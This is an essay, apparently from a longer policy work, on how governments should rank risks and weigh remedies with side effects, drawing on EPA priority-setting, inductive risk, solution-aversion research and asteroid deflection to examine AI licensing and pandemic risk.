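*Unfinished Business*, which EPA published in February 1987, compared 31 environmental problems. Morgenstern (1987), who directed EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, explained in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* how about 75 of the agency's managers and experts produced the report over nine months. The staff judged each problem on four kinds of risk: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damage to materials. They kept four separate lists and did not combine them. No problem ranked high on all four. Global warming, for example, ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for health.

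EPA was doing little about indoor radon, ozone depletion and global warming, which its experts ranked relatively high, and a lot about hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks, which they ranked medium or low. Its priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. Congress's auditors at the GAO put part of the blame on the dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own standards, that left EPA little freedom to set priorities across its programmes.

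Morgenstern was careful not to conclude that EPA was working on the wrong problems. The staff had deliberately left out how easy each risk was to control, which kept the project manageable and reassured participants, because the list could not directly determine their budgets. They had also measured only the risk that remained under existing controls. A river might rank low because EPA was already spending heavily to keep factory waste out of it, and cutting that spending could bring the danger back.

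Morgenstern still suspected that more money should go to large, neglected risks. He expected the first steps against any problem to be the most cost-effective, and thought research and public education would probably be worthwhile even where regulation was difficult. That presumption is sensible, and it also applies to an engineered pandemic, where a government that rejects licensing may not have taken those first steps yet. But Morgenstern admitted that EPA had not done the analysis to support the presumption.

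Spending is also a poor measure of priority. In *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, Driesen (2001) pointed out that a lawyer may spend more time on an antitrust case than on a simple divorce because the antitrust case is harder, not because she cares less about the other client. EPA might likewise spend more on a chemical dump than on radon because digging up a dump costs more than telling people to test their basements. Driesen concluded that nobody yet knew whether American regulators had a serious problem with their priorities.

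### "Worst Things First?"

*Worst things first?* (1994) collects papers from a November 1992 meeting in Annapolis, Maryland, where the research organisation Resources for the Future brought together EPA officials and their critics. Mary O'Brien called her paper a proposal to address environmental problems rather than rank them. Other critics proposed pollution prevention, environmental justice, and a strategy based on innovation as alternatives to EPA's approach. One of their main objections was that ranking problems might be an intellectual exercise when the country needed solutions.

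Peter Montague, who credited O'Brien with many of his ideas, made the objection more bluntly in RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News' *Risk Assessment* (1994). He argued that officials who rank problems are deciding which ones to ignore. He suggested that every business publish an audit of the ways it could reduce its damage to health and the environment, so that the public could press it to adopt the better ones. He also distrusted the companies that paid for research on ranking. Dow, DuPont and Monsanto supported the risk centre at Resources for the Future, and he thought they would rather deal with experts than with the public.

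Montague wanted a national commitment to solve every environmental problem, but a county with two inspectors would still have to decide where to send them first. His case for the audits is better, because a factory that has to list its alternatives may discover a cheap way to stop using a poison, which a national list of problems would never reveal.

EPA's scientific advisers had already tried to combine the two approaches. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) also treats comparing risks as a way to help choose between policies. According to EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities*, the advisers' most important recommendation was to look for the most promising opportunities to reduce the most serious risks. Neither a large risk with no promising remedy nor a trivial risk with an excellent one would fit that description.

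Several states ran their own projects. Richard Minard, who had directed Vermont's, wrote in the magazine Resources in 1996 that it was a serious mistake to treat a ranking of risks as a sufficient guide to budgets. In his experience, the most effective plans came from comparing how much risk each proposal would remove. The rankings were still useful because they got people's attention and prompted questions such as how indoor air could be a greater threat to health than a toxic dump.

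People can also use a ranking for purposes its authors did not intend. According to LSU Law, people who wanted to require a cost-benefit test for every environmental rule later used *Unfinished Business* as a "cudgel". Environmentalists generally opposed that requirement, and industry supported it.

### Why the estimate came first

American regulators usually estimated a risk before discussing what to do about it, a habit that owed much to a 1983 National Research Council report known as the Red Book. The Red Book divided risk assessment into four steps. Scientists find out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm changes with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to, and then combine the answers into an overall estimate. The Red Book recommended that agencies keep this work conceptually distinct from risk management, the choice of what to do. By 1987 EPA was applying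 the approach in places such as California's Santa Clara Valley, where it was dealing with the environmental effects of high-tech industry (EPA Journal, 1987).

The purpose was to keep policy wishes out of the estimates. Suppose a solvent causes 40 cancers a year and replacing it would cost $2 billion. An official who thinks this is too expensive can say so, and other people can argue with her. If she instead presses her scientists for a lower number and they report 4 cancers, everyone else will believe the solvent is nearly harmless. When somebody later invents a $50 million substitute, the next official may not consider it, because nobody told him the objection had been the price.

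Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk of an engineered pandemic because they dislike licensing makes the same mistake. Under the Red Book's rule, they can still oppose licensing, but they have to state their estimate of the risk separately.

### Starting with the solutions

Adam Finkel edited the Annapolis papers with Dominic Golding and later ran health regulation at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2011 he proposed that agencies reverse the usual order by first asking how good the available solutions are, then studying the risk as far as necessary to choose between them.

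One of his reasons was that the analysis would then have a natural end. If a safer solvent costs the same as the old one, a regulator can recommend it without spending five more years finding out whether the old one causes 20 cancers a year or 60.

Finkel also thought that agencies would reduce risk more if they ranked remedies, instead of announcing how much reduction would be ideal. When the EPA revised its limit on fine particles in 2006, for example, it considered annual averages of 15 and 14 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Finkel dismissed this as trying out numbers. Choosing between those limits doesn't settle whether to put filters on power stations or replace old diesel engines.

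His last reason was that people who look for solutions may find one that deals with several risks at once, and that the public can join in the discussion. He mentioned a proposal to filter the taps people drink from and slightly relax the standards for water used in toilets and washing machines. Someone working out the acceptable concentration of each chemical in household water would be unlikely to think of this.

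Finkel was wary of claims that a remedy would create new dangers. He argued that industry had made up many of the most publicised trade-offs to discourage regulators, citing responses that were never plausible. He thought regulators should have treated other trade-offs as a reason to look for an affordable way to control both risks. But he accepted that many trade-offs are real. After OSHA restricted the solvent methylene chloride in 1997, manufacturers aggressively promoted an unregulated substitute, 1-bromopropane, that was already known to be toxic to nerves. Tests later showed that it also causes cancer in animals.

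The claim that licensing entrenches large AI companies deserves the same scrutiny. Companies that want no rules have a reason to exaggerate the risk, and legislators may be able to reduce it by paying small developers' testing costs. If entrenchment is still likely, it is a real harm of licensing.

Finkel didn't think his proposal conflicted with the Red Book. After talking to many of its original committee members, he concluded that they had never opposed a back-and-forth between scientists and decision-makers, so long as the two jobs stayed conceptually separate. On this view, the available remedies may determine which questions scientists study, but the answers shouldn't depend on which policy the government prefers. A government considering DNA screening needs to know how many terrorists would have to order DNA from a supplier, and one considering licensing needs to know how many would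 rely on a licensed company's model.

If governments start with solutions, a large risk without a good remedy can disappear from the agenda. In 1987 solar power was very expensive, so an agency that compared only the solutions then available might have given up on global warming. An estimate of the risk would have shown why research into cheaper solar power was worth funding.

### Comparing one risk with another

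In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed a method for judging remedies that create new risks. They compare the target risk, which the remedy is meant to reduce, with the "countervailing" risks it creates, which are its side risks. They ask how likely and how severe each harm is, how many people it affects, how certain the evidence is, when the harm would occur and who would suffer it. They also sort the cases by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people:

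| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

A licence that prevents a pandemic but entrenches a few companies would mostly be a risk transformation. This is the hardest case to judge, because deaths and lost political freedom cannot be measured in a common unit, and the people who lose power may not be the people the licence saves.

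One of their cases is American fuel-economy standards. Congress passed them in 1975 to save oil, and carmakers met them partly by building lighter cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash. In 1989 Graham and the economist Robert Crandall estimated that the standards had made that year's cars about 500 pounds lighter and raised their occupants' risk of death by 14 to 27 percent. They expected this to cause 2,200 to 3,900 more deaths over the cars' first ten years.

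Other researchers have disputed such figures, partly because a lighter car does less damage to whatever it hits. In 2002 a National Research Council panel estimated that smaller, lighter vehicles had caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993, though two members dissented. The panel attributed only some of the reduction in size and weight to the standards.

But even if Graham and Crandall were right, the deaths did not make the United States less dependent on oil. They were a reason to look for a better remedy. The government later found one by setting easier targets for cars with a larger footprint (the area between the wheels), which gave carmakers less reason to meet the standards by making cars smaller. Someone who treated the original standards as the only possible remedy would have missed this option.

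### The 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to rank 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them judged each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

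Assuming no new measures, the five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm, intentionally or not. Competitive dynamics are races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The order of the five risks means little because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

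With pragmatic mitigation, the average severity of all 24 risks fell. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm fell too, but by different amounts:

| Risk | No new mitigation | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

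Five risks stayed above 10 percent. Three of them are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation. The other two are environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

These percentages are less alarming than they look, because "catastrophic" harm included a loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Forecasters in earlier tournaments used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, and gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The experts in the new study also had no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them.

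The rank of power centralisation also depends on how the scale compares different harms. The EPA's staff kept health and ecosystems on separate lists, but Saeri and colleagues combined ten types of harm, including physical injury and damage to democracy, into one scale. They concede that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than more than 1 million. If so, the scale understates the worst outcomes of concentrated power.

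Still, the second column is useful for deciding what to do. Mitigation removes more than half of the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics but only about two-fifths of that from power centralisation. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. If the experts are right, a government with money for ordinary safety measures may get more from spending it to address the race between developers, while concentrated power needs remedies that nobody has worked out well yet.

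Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly examine the costs or side effects of mitigation, or ask the experts which measures would work. Some side risks could still have shown up in the answers. Experts who expected safety rules to strengthen a few companies could have rated power centralisation as worse with mitigation than without it, but on average the experts rated it as less severe with mitigation.

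The experts did not rate licensing itself, so this does not answer its critics. Saeri and colleagues let each expert imagine a set of measures, so one may have pictured licences and another antitrust cases against the largest companies. Asking about "cost-effective" measures also encouraged them to leave out any that would do more harm than good.

Saeri and colleagues suggest another Delphi study to assess how effective and practical particular mitigations are. The study would be more useful for the dispute over licensing if it also covered side risks. The experts could take several remedies for an engineered pandemic, such as licensing, DNA screening and new vaccine factories, and estimate how each would change the chance of a pandemic and the concentration of power. A critic could then show that licensing was the worst of the three without obscuring how large the experts thought the pandemic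 risk was.

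## May a remedy's cost affect what we believe about the risk?

The harm that licensing would do is no evidence about how likely terrorists are to engineer a pandemic. A remedy's harms can indirectly raise the probability of a catastrophe, because governments are less likely to adopt a harmful remedy, but a sceptic needs them to lower it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if governments do nothing, and a remedy would halve it. If the remedy does so little harm that every government will adopt it, a forecaster should put the chance at 5 percent. If it does so much harm that there is only a 20 percent chance of anyone adopting it, she should say 9 percent.

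Philosophers of science have a better argument for letting costs in. It is about how much evidence people need before they accept a claim.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

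Suppose a government must either treat a danger as real and license AI models, or treat it as unreal and leave them alone. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. *F* is the harm of a false alarm, in which the government licenses models for nothing. *M* is the harm of a miss, meaning how much worse off the country would be without licensing if the danger were real. Licensing is the better choice when

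*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F ÷ (F + M)*.

If *M* is 90 and *F* is 10, the government should license models once the probability exceeds 10 percent. If it then discovers that licensing would entrench a few companies, which raises *F* to 30, the threshold rises to 25 percent. A government that puts the probability at 15 percent should therefore drop its plan, even though it still thinks the danger is just as likely.

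Someone who says "I don't accept that AI could cause a catastrophe" may only mean that the evidence is too weak to justify licensing. That can be a sensible position, but it is a decision about what to do, not a belief about the risk. The same person might accept the danger as a reason for screening DNA orders. If unnecessary screening did 1 unit of harm and failing to screen against a real danger did 100, screening would be justified once the probability of the danger exceeded about 1 percent.

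Wrongly dismissing a catastrophe also does harm. If that harm, *M*, is 990, the threshold for licensing is 1 percent when the harm of licensing, *F*, is 10, and about 3 percent when *F* is 30. Tripling *F* would therefore change the decision only for a government whose estimate of the risk lay between those two figures. A sceptic who demands more evidence because licensing is harmful has to let the other side demand less because a pandemic is worse. But someone worried about a pandemic can't use the size of the possible loss as evidence that it will happen, either.

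### Jeffrey's reply

Three years after Rudner's article, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. One of his examples was a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet treating a monkey, so no single verdict on the vaccine suits them both, though they can use the same probability.

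Jeffrey's rule also prevents people from counting the same harm twice. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent, but reports 15 percent because she knows that licensing would be harmful. The legislators have already taken that harm into account in setting their threshold for licensing at 25 percent. They reject licensing, although they would have adopted it if she had reported 30 percent.

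The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Counting them as cancer risked a false alarm and needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risked missing a poison.

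Someone who tests AI models faces similar choices. Suppose she asks a model 100 questions about a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles making a virus. Twenty answers are clearly good enough to follow, 40 are clearly useless, and 40 are correct except for one vague step. The model's success rate is 20 percent or 60 percent, depending on whether she counts the vague answers as successes. She can report both figures, as Jeffrey would want. But if her study involves ten such choices with two options each, there are 1,024 combinations, and no legislator will read them all. She will have to make some of the choices herself, and she should say which kind of mistake she was trying to avoid.

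In her later work, Douglas argued that the consequences of a mistake may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but may not serve as a reason to believe the claim. A tester respects this distinction if she counts vague answers as failures because a false alarm would be harmful, and tells her readers so, but not if she concludes that the model is harmless because she hates licensing.

### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

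Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This principle is a version of what political philosophers call public justification. It limits what a government may do, so a citizen could put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent and still think the government had no right to require licenses for AI models.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor support the principle with the fight over California's AI safety bill in 2024. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests. But in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed it did so mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons. This first-hand account of why people objected is some evidence of how they will react to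 the next bill, but it doesn't establish that they were right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is also lopsided, because it requires a justification for restricting a company but not for exposing other people to risk. Suppose a company wants to train a model that a third of the relevant experts think might escape the company's control. The company can reasonably reject the belief that the model is dangerous, but the people who would suffer if it escaped can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. If the government stops the company, it restricts the company's freedom on the basis of one disputed belief, and if it does nothing, everyone else bears a risk on the basis of the other.

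Governments often reject this asymmetry. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even if its own scientists reasonably believe it is. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that drugs have a long record of killing people, whereas no AI model has caused a catastrophe. But their principle would then depend on the strength of the evidence, as it did with discrimination by AI.

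In their reply to Thompson for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution. The more of their three marks of an extraordinary intervention a policy has, the stronger the justification they ask for. They also consider a precautionary policy more extraordinary if something less restrictive would deal with the risk. In terms of inductive risk, they raise the threshold for action because false alarms of this kind are especially harmful.

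The marks are easier to judge when applied to actual and possible policies:

| Policy | Restricts before harm | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses normal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 export order against Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A licensing law passed by Congress | Yes | Yes | No |
| A DNA screening law passed by Congress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money for hospital security | No | No | No |

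The marks identify the June order well. But they don't distinguish a licensing law from a screening law, though Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing and want better screening. Like a model developer, a DNA supplier that has done nothing wrong would have to follow rules meant to prevent an attack that hasn't happened. The difference is that checking a DNA order is a far smaller burden than losing permission to sell a model. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a spectrum, so they can account for this difference, but then most of their case against licensing depends on how much harm it does.

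### Forecasting catastrophe and forecasting concentration

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recognise two ways to ground a probability. A car insurer can use a record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from a precise model of the game. They see no useful record or precise model for AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They think the consequences of AI policies are just as unclear, "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

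The same essay predicts, without any such hedge, that nonproliferation would reduce competition and increase concentration in the market for AI models. It also predicts that, with limited exceptions, safety measures based on nonproliferation would make AI's risks worse in the long run. If nobody knows even the direction of a policy's effects, these forecasts are doubtful too.

The forecast about the market can partly meet the standard, because there is evidence of what happens when governments impose expensive rules on an industry, including the studies of the GDPR and of medical devices described earlier. These cases make some increase in market concentration plausible, but they don't establish how large it would be, and none of them closely resembles a licence that only the largest developers need.

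The more frightening forecast, in which licensing lets a few people dominate whole societies, is much harder to support. There have been many tyrannies, but none began with a licensing law for software. People who fear an AI-assisted pandemic can likewise point to many past pandemics. If Narayanan and Kapoor's standard rules out a 1 percent estimate for that kind of pandemic, it also rules out a 1 percent estimate for permanently entrenched power.

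"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't put a number on either danger, so it could reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people, and that the government should therefore leave people free when every forecast is shaky. That reply is consistent, but it would rest on the public justification principle, and the paper's forecasts of concentration would add little to it. The paper also calls normal technology the "median outcome", which is itself a rough claim about probability and rests on a disputed comparison with earlier technologies.

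Giving up on probabilities would also mean that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't use Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, that experts need only report probabilities. If experts have no usable probability to report, somebody must decide whether to treat the danger as real, and how serious a mistake would be affects that decision, as Rudner said. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help however AI develops can't show which of two risks is larger, because it only compares policies.

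A vague estimate of the risk is sometimes enough to act on. Suppose every serious forecast of a catastrophe lay between 0.5 and 10 percent. A government that would adopt a cheap defence at any risk above 0.2 percent could go ahead without deciding which forecast was right. If its threshold for licensing were 5 percent, the forecasts wouldn't settle whether to go ahead, and it would have to admit that it had based its decision on something else.

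### Solution aversion

Some people let their dislike of a policy change what they believe about the problem. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. Campbell told Duke Today in 2014 that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some participants then read about government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market policy based on green technology. Republicans were much more likely to believe the warming forecast if they had read about the free-market policy.

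Press reports differ on how much more likely Republicans were to accept climate science after reading about green technology than after reading about regulation, apparently because they used different measures. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), a column by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports that 17 percent of Republicans who read about regulation agreed with the UN's climate panel, compared with 64 percent of those who read about green technology. About 80 percent of Democrats agreed in both cases. *How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate* (2014), a New York Times blog post, reports that only 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement had said. The College Fix's *Shocking study conservatives don't reject climate change* reports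 an increase from 22 to 55 percent.

The effect is large on either measure, but the experiments were small. According to Duke Today, each one it described had fewer than 200 participants, only some of them Republicans. The gap also doesn't show which group of Republicans had the distorted view. Regulation may have made one group too sceptical, or the prospect of green technology may have made the other too ready to agree.

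Like conservatives, supporters of gun control in the crime study were more sceptical about a problem when the solution conflicted with their views. *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment with 438 people, found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the text they read emphasised government regulation. Liberals became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the text emphasised market solutions. That is an opinion about a remedy, so it isn't evidence that they had changed their minds about the virus.

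Larger studies have given less support to theories of this kind. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether people doubt climate science to excuse their own behaviour. They surveyed 4,000 American adults, and the journal had accepted their design before they collected data. In one part of the experiment, about 800 people could let $20 go to a climate charity or keep it for themselves. Another 800 could only divide the $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of recent warming.

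If people use doubt as an excuse, the first group should have guessed a higher number. About 41 percent of that group kept the money, but its average guess was 33, compared with 36 in the other group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. The rest of the experiment found no effect either. For example, when participants could choose a video that played down climate change, those who had been able to take the money were no more likely to choose it.

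This counts against one kind of motivated denial, but it isn't a replication of Campbell and Kay. Stoetzer and Zimmermann gave people a selfish reason to doubt climate science, whereas Campbell and Kay gave them a policy they disliked. Stoetzer and Zimmermann also paid participants up to $4 for an accurate guess, which may have discouraged them from deceiving themselves. The two researchers suggest that political identity could be a stronger motive than self-interest. In the group that could not keep the money, Republicans guessed 13 more doubters than Democrats.

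*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Campbell and Kay are co-authors, so the free-market message was probably one of the ten. Six messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between the parties, though a free-market message should work much better on Republicans if they had been denying the problem because they dislike regulation.

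The general result doesn't show how well that one message did, and an attitude towards the environment differs from an estimate of future warming. Even so, a jump of 30 or 40 points in a small experiment looks doubtful when a very large one found effects of 1 to 4 points. Solution aversion is probably real in some settings but much weaker than the 2014 percentages suggest.

Distrust of the source may also explain some of it. A reader who sees a scientific claim next to a demand for a carbon tax may suspect that the writer is an activist and trust the claim less. That judgement might be mistaken, but it wouldn't be wishful thinking.

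### People who want the remedy

The opposite bias should be just as common. Someone who has always wanted the government to control large technology companies may find stories about dangerous AI easy to believe, and so may someone who sells safety audits. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, call this solution attraction. They paired issues on which liberals and conservatives had similar views with either a liberal or a conservative solution. In four experiments, the two sides' views diverged because people played down problems whose solutions they disliked and exaggerated problems whose solutions they liked.

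But the measure in these experiments combined how concerning an issue is with how much attention or priority it deserves. Someone who learns that a problem's only remedy is terrible has good reason to give the problem less priority. So part of what Kafka and colleagues measured could have been sensible, at least for participants who thought the solution they read about was the only one.

The value of a warning as evidence, when it comes from someone who would profit from the remedy, depends on whether she would have given it even if the danger weren't real. Suppose a listener starts by thinking there is a 10 percent chance of some danger. An impartial expert would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After hearing her warning, the listener should raise his estimate to 50 percent. A company that hopes to benefit from licensing would warn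 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise his estimate only to about 11 percent.

The company's interest makes its warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to lower the estimate below 10 percent. A listener who concludes from a self-interested warning that the danger is fake has gone too far. Likewise, reassurance from a company that wants no rules is nearly worthless, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. A warning is more informative when the speaker would lose by it, for example if an AI company asked for inspections that would delay its own products.

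### What is known about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people change their estimate of an AI risk after reading about licensing or another remedy. Anyone who says that sceptics of AI catastrophe suffer from solution aversion, or that worriers are rationalising a wish for control, is extrapolating from research on climate change, crime and COVID-19.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They name the choice of policy tools as one of four things that could make AI a partisan issue. This makes it more plausible that people who dislike a remedy for an AI risk will doubt the risk itself (solution aversion), but legislators can split over a licensing bill without disagreeing about the danger.

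Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

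This fits the view that the dispute is mostly about how large the risk is. But Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public and make no claims about their motives. A guest could have settled on a reassuring forecast because he dreaded government control of AI, and his argument would still appear in the data as a disagreement about the future.

Even good evidence of bias wouldn't settle who is right. A sceptic who hates licensing may have estimated the risk correctly for a bad reason, so her critics would still have to show what is wrong with her argument.

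### Testing an estimate

People can check whether a remedy's harms are affecting their estimate of a risk by imagining a cheap, harmless remedy instead. Suppose a sceptic who opposes licensing puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 0.1 percent. She can ask what probability she would give if a harmless $10 filter in every laboratory would prevent it. If 1 percent then seems reasonable, the harms of licensing have probably been lowering her estimate. She may still oppose licensing at 1 percent, but she should use the higher figure when she thinks about vaccines.

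People who worry about a risk can check whether their preferred remedy has influenced their estimate by imagining a remedy they would hate. For example, someone who favours licensing and puts the risk at 5 percent could imagine learning that licensing doesn't work and that the only effective defence is to give every hospital and laboratory an unrestricted open model. If he then starts finding reasons why the danger was exaggerated, the appeal of licensing probably influenced his original estimate.

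Both sides can also check whether they apply the same standard of evidence to the forecasts they accept and the ones they reject. A critic who dismisses a forecast of catastrophe because it relies on expert opinion should check what her own forecast of corporate domination relies on. It helps to write down an estimate of the risk before reading any policy proposals, and to note what would change it. A useful note names a result that somebody could obtain, such as "I would double my figure if beginners with a chatbot did much better in the laboratory than beginners with a search engine."

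People aren't very good at guessing what they would believe in other circumstances, so a randomised survey would be more reliable than any of these private tests. Researchers could ask a few hundred AI experts for the probability of an engineered pandemic in the next five years if governments take no new measures. Half would first read about a licensing law, and half about DNA screening. The remedy they read about shouldn't affect their answers, because the question assumes that governments adopt neither. If the experts who had read about licensing gave clearly lower probabilities, that would be the first direct evidence of solution aversion about AI.

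## What if the remedy could itself cause a catastrophe?

A later government could undo much of the harm of a bad licensing law by repealing it or breaking up the companies that profited. But central control of AI might lead to a permanent tyranny. The remedy would then count as a catastrophic risk itself, like the pandemic it was supposed to prevent. Two scientists made a similar argument about asteroids in 1994.

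### The asteroid deflector

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan and the planetary scientist Steven Ostro accepted that the danger from asteroids is real. The impact of an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. But such impacts happen hundreds of thousands of years apart on average, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in a few thousand. Averaged over time, they would kill about 3,000 people a year, compared with the roughly 3 million a year that smoking was killing at the time.

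Some scientists wanted to prepare to deflect a threatening asteroid with nuclear explosions. One big explosion might break the asteroid apart, so they would nudge it with several smaller ones and check its orbit after each. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that the same rockets, bombs and tracking equipment could steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. This would be harder than pushing one away, but not vastly harder.

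A natural impact requires an asteroid already on a collision course, but an attacker could choose from all those that pass nearby. Astronomers then knew of about 100 large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would come close enough to use. But they expected to find about 2,000. With a full catalogue, an attacker might need only a few years to pick an asteroid, change its orbit and crash it into the Earth.

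Suppose the chance of a natural asteroid impact this century is 1 in 5,000, and a deflection system would certainly prevent it. Building the system would still make people less safe if the chance of someone misusing it were more than 1 in 5,000. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, someone could call misuse very unlikely, but the system would still be five times as dangerous as the asteroids.

Sagan and Ostro thought misuse of asteroid deflection technology was probably much more likely than a natural impact. Their main evidence was that people like Hitler and Stalin had come to power in modern industrial states. This shows misuse is possible but not how likely it is, and Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disagrees with them. Sagan also liked to tell the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. According to Skeptic, its people drained a marsh to improve public health,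 but the marsh had protected the city, and their enemies destroyed it once the marsh was gone.

Sagan and Ostro recommended that governments look for asteroids first and develop the means to deflect them only if they found one on a collision course. Six telescopes could find more than 95 percent of the large asteroids within 30 years, for about $300 million. Governments would probably have decades of warning, and by then the technology would probably be cheaper and safer.

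The plan had a gap, because some comets arrive from the outer solar system with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro accepted this, since a defence against such comets was probably unaffordable and would bring even worse risks. They also worried that the survey would frighten people, who would hear about thousands of near misses and might demand a defence against threats that did not exist.

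Their advice to wait is good when somebody can measure the danger cheaply and see it coming decades ahead. Nobody has a comparable way to detect dangerous AI models. A government that waited until it found one might have little time to act, like astronomers who discover a comet a few months before impact.

### Caplan's warning about world government

The economist Bryan Caplan applied a similar argument to politics in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that Stalin and Mao were very secure in power even while they starved millions of people. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because later leaders were unwilling to keep accepting such suffering, not because their systems had become unworkable. Those leaders were unwilling partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

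A totalitarian regime can shut out the rest of the world, but then it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and no freer country for its officials to envy. Technology could also help it keep reformers from taking power. Brain scans might reveal officials who had lost faith in the system, and life-extending drugs might keep the same leader in power for centuries.

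Caplan feared that people would create such a government to protect themselves from other global risks. He imagined a world environmental agency that needed so much control over its members' economies that it gradually became a government. It would start out democratic but might not stay that way.

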